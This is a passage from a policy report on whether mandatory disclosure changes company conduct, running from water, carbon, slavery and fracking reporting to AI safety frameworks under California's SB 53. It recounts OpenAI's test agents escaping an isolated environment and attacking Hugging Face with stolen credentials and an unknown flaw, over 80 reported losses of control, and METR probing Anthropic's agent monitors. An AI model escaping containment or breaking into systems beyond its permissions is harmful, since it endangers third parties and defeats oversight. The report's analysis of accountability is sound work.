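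Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) had better data for drinking water, because Massachusetts had recorded utilities' violations for years before the utilities had to report them to customers. They followed 517 water systems from 1990 to 2003. Among large utilities, which had to mail the report to every customer, violations fell by 30 to 44 percent, the figure Jin cites, and the more serious health violations fell by 40 to 57 percent.

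Some of that improvement may not have reflected cleaner water. Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe later found that some of the state's utilities took extra water samples to avoid a violation. One of the rules limited the percentage of samples that could contain bacteria, so a utility with a bad result could lower its percentage by adding clean samples.

### The UK carbon mandate

Orts, writing in The Regulatory Review, lists greenhouse gas reporting among the successes that Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book omits. The most careful study of such reporting is probably *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021). Since October 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a major stock exchange have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports.

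Large industrial sites in Europe already had to report their emissions under the EU's carbon trading scheme. Independent verifiers checked the figures, and a public register listed them by site. Downar and colleagues traced each site to its ultimate owner, so they could use the same verified measure before and after the mandate instead of relying on what companies chose to disclose. Like the mine safety rule, the mandate mainly gathered public information that had been scattered and put it under the owner's name.

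One study used data from 2009 to 2018 to compare 24 UK companies subject to a disclosure mandate with about 100 listed companies elsewhere in the EU. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. Companies with many sites, several industries or large foreign operations made smaller cuts.

An 8 percent cut is impressive for companies that were already paying for their emissions under the trading scheme. But 24 companies is a small sample, and the estimates vary widely. A 2020 version by Downar and colleagues put the cut at 14 to 18 percent and found that production costs rose by 9 percent. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated a cut of about 16 percent from the same law, using companies' voluntary reports and outside estimates of their emissions. The 2013 regulations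 also introduced reporting on human rights, staff diversity and other environmental matters, which may have contributed to the cut.

The 8 percent is an average of percentage changes, in which a small emitter counts as much as a large one. The UK companies emitted about 808,000 tons a year on average, but the median was about 47,000. The study therefore doesn't show that the group's total emissions fell by 8 percent.

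It also covers only direct emissions. A company that shut its own power plant and bought electricity instead would look cleaner in the data, even if the electricity came from coal. The mandate does count purchased energy, but not the rest of the supply chain. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain, including from customers' use of its products, average 11.4 times the direct and purchased-energy emissions the mandate covers.

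### When companies report on their own efforts

Other laws require companies to explain what they are doing about a problem. Companies can often comply by saying that they are doing nothing, or that they don't know.

| Law | Companies covered | What they must report | Least demanding answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU non-financial reporting directive, from 2017 | Large listed companies, banks and insurers with over 500 staff | Policies and results on the environment, staff, human rights and corruption | "We have no policy", with a reason |
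| California supply-chain law, from 2012 | Retailers and manufacturers with over $100 million in worldwide receipts | Whether they check and audit suppliers for slavery and trafficking | "We do not" |
| UK Modern Slavery Act, from 2015 | Companies with turnover of at least £36 million | Steps taken against slavery in their business and supply chains | "We have taken no steps" |
| US conflict-minerals rule, first reports in 2014 | SEC-registered companies whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold | Whether the minerals may have financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo | "We could not determine the origin" |

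The first conflict-minerals reports show that companies can comply with a disclosure rule without providing useful information. In *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, Yong Kim and Gerald Davis (2016) examined these reports, from more than 1,300 companies. Almost 80 percent said they could not determine which country their minerals came from, and only about 1 percent could say with confidence that their products were free of conflict minerals. Several layers of suppliers may separate a phone maker from the mine, and a smelter mixes ore from many places. A reporting duty could not make companies disclose what they had no way of finding out, but it could give them a reason to start asking their suppliers.

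Some buyers changed their conduct by avoiding minerals from the region, but this did not clearly benefit the people living there. *More Legislation, More Violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) found that battles, looting and attacks on civilians became more common in eastern Congo after the law passed. The Congolese government had also suspended mining there for several months, so it is hard to separate the law's effect from that of the suspension.

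The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, estimated in 2021 that about two in five companies covered by the UK's Modern Slavery Act had failed to comply even formally with its reporting duty, and no company had faced an injunction for it. By contrast, Guoman She's study of the California law, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (2022), found that companies under the law checked their suppliers more than comparable companies did, and that their suppliers' human rights records improved. The effects were larger where campaigners or shareholders were already putting pressure on the company. Abuse in supply chains is hard to observe, however, so results like these depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

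Peter Fiechter, Jörg-Markus Hitz and Nico Lehmann (2022) studied the EU directive by comparing European companies with similar American ones. The European companies increased their social and environmental activities, starting before the first reports were due. This suggests managers wanted something to report. But the study relied on commercial sustainability data, much of which comes from companies' own documents, so better reporting could be mistaken for better conduct.

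Evidence from China doesn't have this problem. Downar and colleagues describe a study by Chen, Hung and Wang (2018), which found that water pollution and sulphur dioxide emissions fell in cities where companies had to publish social responsibility reports. The companies also became less profitable, as we would expect if they were spending money to reduce pollution. Narrative reports can apparently change conduct, although these companies may have read the reporting order as a sign of what the government wanted them to do.

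In 2022 the EU replaced its directive with a far more detailed one that would have covered about 50,000 companies. In December 2025, before most of them had filed anything, the European Parliament and member states agreed to limit the new directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. They acted on complaints about cost and competitiveness, not on evidence that the reports had no effect. Companies with between 500 and 1,000 employees that reported under the old directive will no longer have to, so researchers may be able to see whether their conduct gets worse.

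### Fracking: disclosure with trade secrets

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, involves pumping water, sand and chemicals into a well to crack the rock and release oil or gas. It resembles frontier AI in that the technology developed quickly, federal regulation was light, companies regarded their methods as trade secrets, and much of the potential harm fell on people who were not their customers. McFeeley (2014), in *Falling Through the Cracks*, wrote that more than 15 million Americans lived within a mile of a recently drilled well.

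In 2005, Congress exempted most fracking from the main federal law on underground injection, and no federal rule required companies to disclose the detailed composition of their fluids, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing*. When federal intervention began to look possible, the industry and state regulators built a website, FracFocus, where companies could disclose their chemicals. States later required companies to use it or accepted it as one way to comply with their disclosure rules, as Wiseman recounts in *The Private Role in Public Fracturing Disclosure and Regulation*. Wang found that oil and gas companies more visible to the public were more likely to disclose voluntarily.

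Between 2010 and 2015, eighteen states with fracking made disclosure mandatory. For each new well, the operator had to report its own name, the exact location, the dates of the work, the volume of water, and the name, identification number and concentration of each chemical. Deadlines were typically 30 to 120 days after the operator started or completed the well.

Every state allowed exemptions for trade secrets, though states differed in how many conditions an operator had to meet to get one. An exempt operator could leave out a chemical's name and identification number but usually still had to report how much of the chemical it used, so readers knew that something was missing and roughly how much. SB 53 similarly requires a developer to describe the character of a redaction.

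#### Did the water become cleaner?

Bonetti and colleagues combined records of 154,324 fracked wells with 325,351 measurements of rivers, lakes and streams in 16 states from 2006 to 2019. They looked at the salts bromide, chloride, barium and strontium. Fracking brings very salty water up from deep underground, so these salts are a sign that wastewater has reached a stream. Government agencies and others had measured them for years, so the study did not depend on operators' reports.

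States introduced disclosure rules at different times. Bonetti and colleagues compared watersheds with fracking to nearby ones without it, before and after each state's rule began. Salt concentrations fell by 9 to 14 percent, although the bromide result was generally not statistically significant. A 2023 version of the paper, *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, reported 9 to 17 percent.

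Several checks make it more likely that disclosure was responsible. Other measures of water quality that have no particular link to fracking did not fall. Salt levels also did not fall significantly in places with only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover. Before disclosure, salt concentrations typically jumped between 91 and 180 days after drilling began, when a new well produces the most wastewater. After disclosure, that jump was 22 percent smaller. In four states with suitable records, spills and leaks became 5 to 6 percent less likely in a given month.

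Over 90 percent of the reduction came from cleaner wells, not from less drilling. Making wells cleaner may have been expensive. Bonetti and colleagues cite an estimate that preventing casing leaks adds about $800,000 to the cost of a well, and treating wastewater properly adds $1.6 million, when a well costs between $4 million and $12 million. We don't know how many operators took these steps, but disclosure may sometimes lead to more than the cheap changes that food companies made. The benefit to health is less certain, because the earlier contamination was well below toxic levels.

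After the rules took effect, local newspapers published more articles about fracking's effects on the environment, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in counties that already had a newspaper or an environmental group, where listed companies owned a larger share of the wells, and where states set shorter deadlines. The improvement also grew each time FracFocus made its records easier to use, as it did in 2015 when it allowed bulk downloads after years of complaints from campaigners.

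Exemptions for secret ingredients seem to have done little to weaken the effect of disclosure. Water quality improved somewhat more in states that made exemptions harder to get, but the difference was not statistically significant. This makes sense because the chemicals were not the main cause of the pollution. Operators reported using a smaller share of hazardous chemicals, but streams became cleaner mainly because operators handled wastewater more carefully, which the forms did not cover. The forms probably helped by showing who was drilling and where, which they did even when an operator kept an ingredient secret.

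#### What rivals learned

Oil and gas companies had warned that disclosure would give away valuable secrets, and they were partly right. Pennsylvania required operators to send their chemical lists to the regulator in February 2011 and made the lists public through FracFocus in April 2012. Until then, outsiders could see them only through a paid service that was often more than a year behind, or by booking an appointment to read about 25 paper files a day. *Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2021) uses these early records to compare the same kind of information before and after competitors could easily see it.

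They scored the similarity of the fluids in each pair of wells from 0, for no chemicals in common, to 1, for fluids they could not tell apart. The score is AB ÷ (A + B − AB), where A is the share of the first well's fluid, by concentration, that consists of chemicals also used in the second well, and B is the corresponding share for the second well. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.5, the score is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44.

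Two companies' wells used more similar fluids when the later company could have looked up the earlier company's fluid before choosing its own. Wells also produced more gas if their fluids resembled those of the most productive companies, but only if those companies' fluids were public at the time. For one operator, an otherwise average well would produce 520,000 cubic feet of gas per foot in its first six months, instead of 403,000, if its fluid's similarity to the public fluids of successful wells rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Fetter and colleagues do not claim to have proved that copying caused the extra gas, and their 2021 paper is an unfinished draft.

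Fracking companies that others copied had less reason to experiment. Among the most productive quarter of operators, the share of wells with experimental chemical mixtures fell from 15 percent before the disclosure rule to 5.7 percent afterwards, according to NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019). This happened even though operators could claim exemptions for their most valuable chemicals.

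AI developers could make the same complaint if they had to publish detailed test methods and safeguards. The public might gain if a careless developer copied a careful one, but the careful developer would have less commercial reason to invent better safeguards. We can't use the fracking example to judge the risk that attackers would exploit published details, because a well didn't become more dangerous when a rival learned what was in its drilling fluid.

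### Could AI risk reporting follow climate reporting?

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI reporting should follow the path of climate reporting. They searched documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any mention of 24 AI risks, and estimated that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none of them. In their account, climate reporting began with inconsistent voluntary statements. Researchers then measured what companies disclosed, a task force issued common recommendations in 2017, and governments eventually made reporting mandatory, after which "company behavior changed".

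Their evidence for that last step is the 8 percent cut that Downar and colleagues found. But the UK mandate began in 2013, four years before the task force's recommendations, so the cut isn't evidence of what those recommendations or the laws based on them achieved. Companies under the mandate also had to measure their emissions in a standard unit, have them verified and pay for them before it began, and none of those conditions would apply to the proposed AI reports.

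Saeri and colleagues want every large company to report on a core set of AI risks, plus others that depend on its industry and its role in developing or using AI. Each company would also have to say which safeguards address each risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one safeguard, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. Matching safeguards to risks would let readers see which risks had no listed safeguard, though not whether the listed safeguards worked.

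Without a common measure, though, the reports would probably resemble modern slavery statements more than carbon totals. "We recognise the risk of AI misalignment" would count as an acknowledgement in the study, whatever the company did next. Saeri and colleagues say that acknowledging a risk is not the same as managing it, and that companies sometimes disclose strategically instead of changing their practices. Only 15 percent of the general-purpose AI developers in their sample acknowledged misalignment, while 85 percent acknowledged discrimination. A mandate could easily raise the misalignment figure without making any model safer.

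Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz reviewed the wider evidence in *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (2021). They concluded that a mandate can change what companies do, for better or worse, but that much depends on how specific the standards are and whether anyone enforces them. They also warned that companies may respond with boilerplate. SB 53 does reasonably well on enforcement but poorly on specific standards.

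A mandate's effect may also depend on whether the company is publicly listed. Fracking disclosure had larger effects where listed companies owned more of the wells, and the UK carbon study covers only listed companies. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (2024), a study of private companies in France, notes that little is known about how to design such mandates for private companies. Saeri and colleagues had to leave OpenAI and Anthropic out of their sample because neither was listed.

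Fracking disclosure is a better precedent for AI than the carbon mandate because it shows that disclosure can work even when companies keep some secrets and the forms don't measure the harm. But the people who pressured the operators knew which company was drilling near their homes, and anyone could test the nearest stream for salt. Outsiders have no equivalent way to check how well an AI developer protects its models' weights.

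## Do regulators and courts read safety frameworks?

Regulators can demand documents that customers and journalists never see, so they are well placed to compare a developer's framework with its conduct, but there is little public evidence that they have. A nonprofit has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, but neither accusation has led to a publicly known penalty. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but only after the company's AI agents had broken into another company's computers, and it sued under broader laws that long predate SB 53.

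### Which officials receive what

Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites and don't have to file them with the California Attorney General, who enforces SB 53. The confidential reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters.

| Body | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident reports and summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Review incident reports, share them with other agencies and publish yearly totals |
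| California Attorney General | Reports from employees about serious dangers or violations | Investigate and sue |
| EU AI Office | Full frameworks and a report on each model, from companies that signed the Code of Practice's safety chapter | Demand more information and test models; the Commission can impose fines |
| New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services, from 2027 | Incident reports, under rules close to California's | Write rules and add publication requirements |
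| Illinois, from 2027 | Statements of who owns each large developer; from 2028, yearly audits that developers must publish | Seek penalties |

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential reports but can't sue, and the Attorney General, who can, doesn't routinely receive them. Suppose a company promises in its framework to monitor its internal AI agents constantly, and reports in a confidential summary that the monitoring failed for a week. Someone at the Office of Emergency Services would have to compare the two documents, recognise a possible violation and alert the Attorney General.

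That takes expertise, and there is little public information about how much these bodies have. The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". SB 53 did not require the Office of Emergency Services to hire similar experts. When the European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, but the office's staff also work on the rest of the AI Act.

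The AI Office has the strongest legal position of these readers. It sent its first information requests in August 2026, the month the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer. California's Attorney General can issue a subpoena but has to ask a court to enforce it if the company resists. The AI Office's requests don't show how closely its staff have read the frameworks.

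### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need extra safeguards?

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made its first accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released the week before. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it could help someone cause significant harm through cyberattacks. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating.

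OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the framework did not require the safeguards in this case because they were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

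Even if its reading was correct, OpenAI also had to be right that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It told Nolan that indirect tests and its internal experts supported this conclusion, but that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

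If the clarification changed what OpenAI had to do, it was a material modification, which OpenAI had to publish and justify, but OpenAI had no such duty if it only explained what the text already meant. The timing also matters, because the duty to follow a framework does little to constrain a developer that can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of a release.

The Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not say whether it was investigating. The Midas Project can't itself sue for the SB 53 penalty.

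### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as the policy document that SB 53 requires. OpenAI says in the framework that it will assess each new model in four risk categories and give it a tier from one to three in each. Every tier has its own safeguards.

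In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not done this for any of its major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these releases didn't mention the tiers but reported results under the Preparedness Framework, which uses different categories and levels.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
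|---|---|---|
| Purpose, according to OpenAI | The "foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks | To explain how its practices fit specific regulatory requirements |
| Main categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement (April 2025 version) | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers one to three |
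| Ratings in the GPT-5.6 and Astra system cards | Yes | No |

The four categories in the newer framework match the four risks that companies assess under the EU's Code of Practice, so OpenAI probably wrote it partly for European regulators. A company may reasonably use one document to make decisions and another to show regulators how those decisions meet the law. But if it makes promises in one and reports results under the other, readers can't easily tell whether it kept the promises.

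The most important gap is loss of control, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. Readers of Astra's system card could see from its Critical rating for cybersecurity that OpenAI considered the model's cyber abilities very dangerous, but they had no equivalent rating for loss of control.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. Whether it did depends partly on facts that outsiders can't see.

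- If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its duty to follow its own framework.
- If it assigned them but left them out of the system cards, it may have broken the separate duty to publish the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model.
- If the Preparedness Framework is the one that counts under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that it assessed the models under the right document. The state could still argue that the unused promises in the other one were misleading.

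SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework but not to tell the state which document that is. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also doesn't cover every kind of harmful manipulation, so OpenAI might have a stronger defence for leaving the harmful manipulation tier out of a system card than for leaving out loss of control.

The September accusation is stronger than the February one because anyone can check that the tiers are missing without judging how autonomous a model is. But it doesn't prove a violation, and California is not publicly known to have sought a penalty under SB 53 over either accusation.

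### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 and a more capable, unreleased model. They escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach its servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

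About 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI then called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better-isolated test environments and faster intervention. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company also asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

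The breach exposed a gap in the law. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any injuries from the attack. The damage was also far below the level the law calls catastrophic. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack if the agents deceived the company to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That depends on technical details, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report.

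The confidential summaries of risk from internal use might have given the state an earlier warning, because OpenAI was running the agents inside the company. But the public can't find out whether any summary mentioned weak isolation or monitoring, or whether anyone at the Office of Emergency Services noticed.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Fifteen states jointly demanded more information from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

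### What California accuses OpenAI of

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Bonta's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The state also says that OpenAI's public assurances of robust monitoring and secure testing environments were misleading.

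OpenAI also told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that this is the company's own count and doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had been open about the problem and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. He also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

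#### Does the case depend on a safety framework?

The first page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance law allows the state to act against conduct that harms or endangers a whole community or a large number of people.

The state could still use an SB 53 violation to support its claim, because a practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks almost any other law. But SB 53 doesn't appear in the opening allegations or in the accounts of the case by CBS News, the Associated Press, the Los Angeles Times and IBTimes UK.

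In its opening allegations, the state doesn't name either of OpenAI's frameworks, but it alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and contrasts the company's safety assurances with its conduct. The state is therefore using OpenAI's statements much as the FTC uses privacy notices in deception cases, which it could have done without SB 53.

The suit also doesn't show that officials were checking frameworks before something went wrong. They opened the investigation after a public breach, and OpenAI disclosed the 80 losses of control to the Attorney General's Office, not in a framework. The published documents may matter more if the state later uses them as evidence of what OpenAI promised or knew.

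### Is a $1 million penalty enough?

The maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation is very small for a company the size of OpenAI. A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in that much in about 13 minutes.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time to earn it at $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law, one violation by one defendant | $2,500 | 2 seconds |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
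| New York or Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

Suppose that following its framework would delay this developer's next release by a week, costing it 1 percent of a week's revenue, or about $7.7 million. It would save money by breaking the promise and paying the $1 million penalty, even if it were certain to be caught. If it had a one in ten chance of paying, the expected penalty would be $100,000.

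The result could change if a court counted violations by the day. If the developer ignored its framework for 90 days, the maximum would be $90 million. At the same one in ten chance, the expected penalty would be $9 million, slightly more than the cost of the delay. Developers can't know in advance how a court would count.

The same uncertainty applies to California's suit. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the maximum would be $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a court counted misleading statements to OpenAI's users in a similar way, the total could be far larger than $400,000.

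#### Pressure beyond the penalty

A court order would probably hurt OpenAI more than the penalties would. California wants the court to make the company monitor its models, test them in secure environments, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). An order that slowed the development of new models could cost OpenAI much more than $1 million. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek only a civil penalty when a company violates its framework, so he would have to use another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law, to get an order like this.

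A lawsuit also gives the state better access to information. During discovery, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can order a company to hand over what it has withheld. In a dispute over missing risk tiers, the state could ask whether OpenAI had assigned them, who decided not to publish them and what the company's lawyers thought the two frameworks required, although the company could refuse to reveal confidential legal advice. The public might not see much of this, because a court can seal trade secrets and security details.

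The effect on reputation is harder to judge, because at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users when California sued. It would be difficult to attribute a lost customer or a departing employee to the Hugging Face case. A finding that OpenAI had misled the public about safety would probably do more damage than a missing line in a system card, because customers would understand it more easily.

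California also has some influence over OpenAI that it lacks over most other developers. OpenAI began as a charity, and the Attorney General oversees charities in the state, so the company needed to satisfy him before it could restructure. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". His office got them through its oversight of charities, before SB 53 took effect.

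Private groups are also seeking court orders. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs must show that the alleged misconduct cost them money or property, which may be difficult for organisations that the AI agents did not attack.

Their case relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a filing that Anthropic made two days earlier to prepare for a public share sale. According to the nonprofits, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the insurance industry could cover. Securities law gives Anthropic a reason to disclose such a risk to investors, but the nonprofits use the disclosure as evidence that the company should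 have to stop. Developers' lawyers may therefore advise them to be less frank about the dangers where the law gives them a choice, including in their safety frameworks.

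## Which researchers, journalists, insurers, investors and rivals read safety frameworks?

Outside government, the easiest readers of safety frameworks to identify are a small group of researchers who compare and score them. Journalists mostly learn what is in the frameworks from those researchers or from watchdogs such as the Midas Project. Insurers, investors and business customers could put more pressure on developers, but there is little evidence that they use the frameworks. Rival developers have a strong reason to read one another's frameworks, because some let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker.

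### How researchers score a framework

The nonprofit SaferAI has published the most detailed ratings. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and published their reasons for each score. All twelve companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework.

The criteria come mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover four areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them and who makes the decisions. The possible scores on each criterion are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent. A framework gets 0 if it doesn't mention the subject and 50 if it covers it reasonably well but leaves important gaps. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than "we may consider". Some criteria count more than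 others within an area, but the areas count equally. Anthropic, for example, scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent, which average to 34 percent overall.

One criterion is whether the company says how much risk it will accept in each area. The company can do this by describing an unacceptable outcome, without giving a number.

| Developer | What its framework says | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Describes outcomes it must prevent for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | 75% |
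| xAI | Sets a limit for misuse of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but sets none for loss of control | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and sets no limit for models that pursue the wrong goals | 10% |

Meta scored higher than xAI because it covers every type of risk, although xAI's limit is more precise. A stricter criterion requires companies to state both the severity and probability of harm, and no company scored more than 10 percent on it. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be for the company to stop.

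Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues hold a young industry to the standards of much older ones. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could do much better by copying their peers.

The scores measure what companies wrote, not how well they manage risk. A developer could score well for defining a threshold that is far too high, or for making a promise it doesn't keep. xAI said in its framework that it would share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a system card. SaferAI also helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its framework, which came third, although Stelling and colleagues disclose this.

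The researchers scored Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy, rather than the separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" the company published in December 2025, because the older policy was more comprehensive. As with OpenAI's two frameworks, the document researchers rate may not be the one a regulator would enforce.

### Do the raters agree?

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't trace a grade to a particular passage, which they can do with Stelling and colleagues' scores.

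A third rating, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers transparency more broadly. It gives 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use their models.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Future of Life Institute, frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall | Wan and colleagues, group |
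|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | Middle |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | Middle |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | Middle |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | Bottom |

The two sets of framework ratings rank these companies in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind change places. Other raters see a larger gap between those two. The site AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the text of the frameworks, while other raters also considered system cards and safety research.

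The Future of Life Institute gave the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- in its "safety frameworks" category, although neither had published a framework. It says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

Transparency ratings differ even more. IBM got 95 out of 100 from Wan and colleagues, the highest score in the index's history. Yet METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled by a nonprofit that tests AI models, says IBM had only summarised its existing practices and not published a framework for severe risks. A company can be very open about how it built a model without saying what it would do if the model became dangerous.

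METR avoids this problem by comparing frameworks without scoring them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on numerical test results, while most others do not. This comparison is more useful than a single grade to a legislator deciding what to require, though a grade is easier to report in a headline.

METR also does more than read what developers publish. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage. The same month, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A developer can act on vulnerabilities like these more easily than on a grade of C+, but METR could find them only because Anthropic gave it access.

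### Do poor scores change what developers do?

Ratings have led developers to disclose more, at least for a while. Companies averaged 37 out of 100 in the first transparency index, in October 2023, and 58 in the second, in May 2024. Every company scored both times had published something new, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. The researchers had asked each company to submit a report for the second edition, so the request itself explains much of the improvement.

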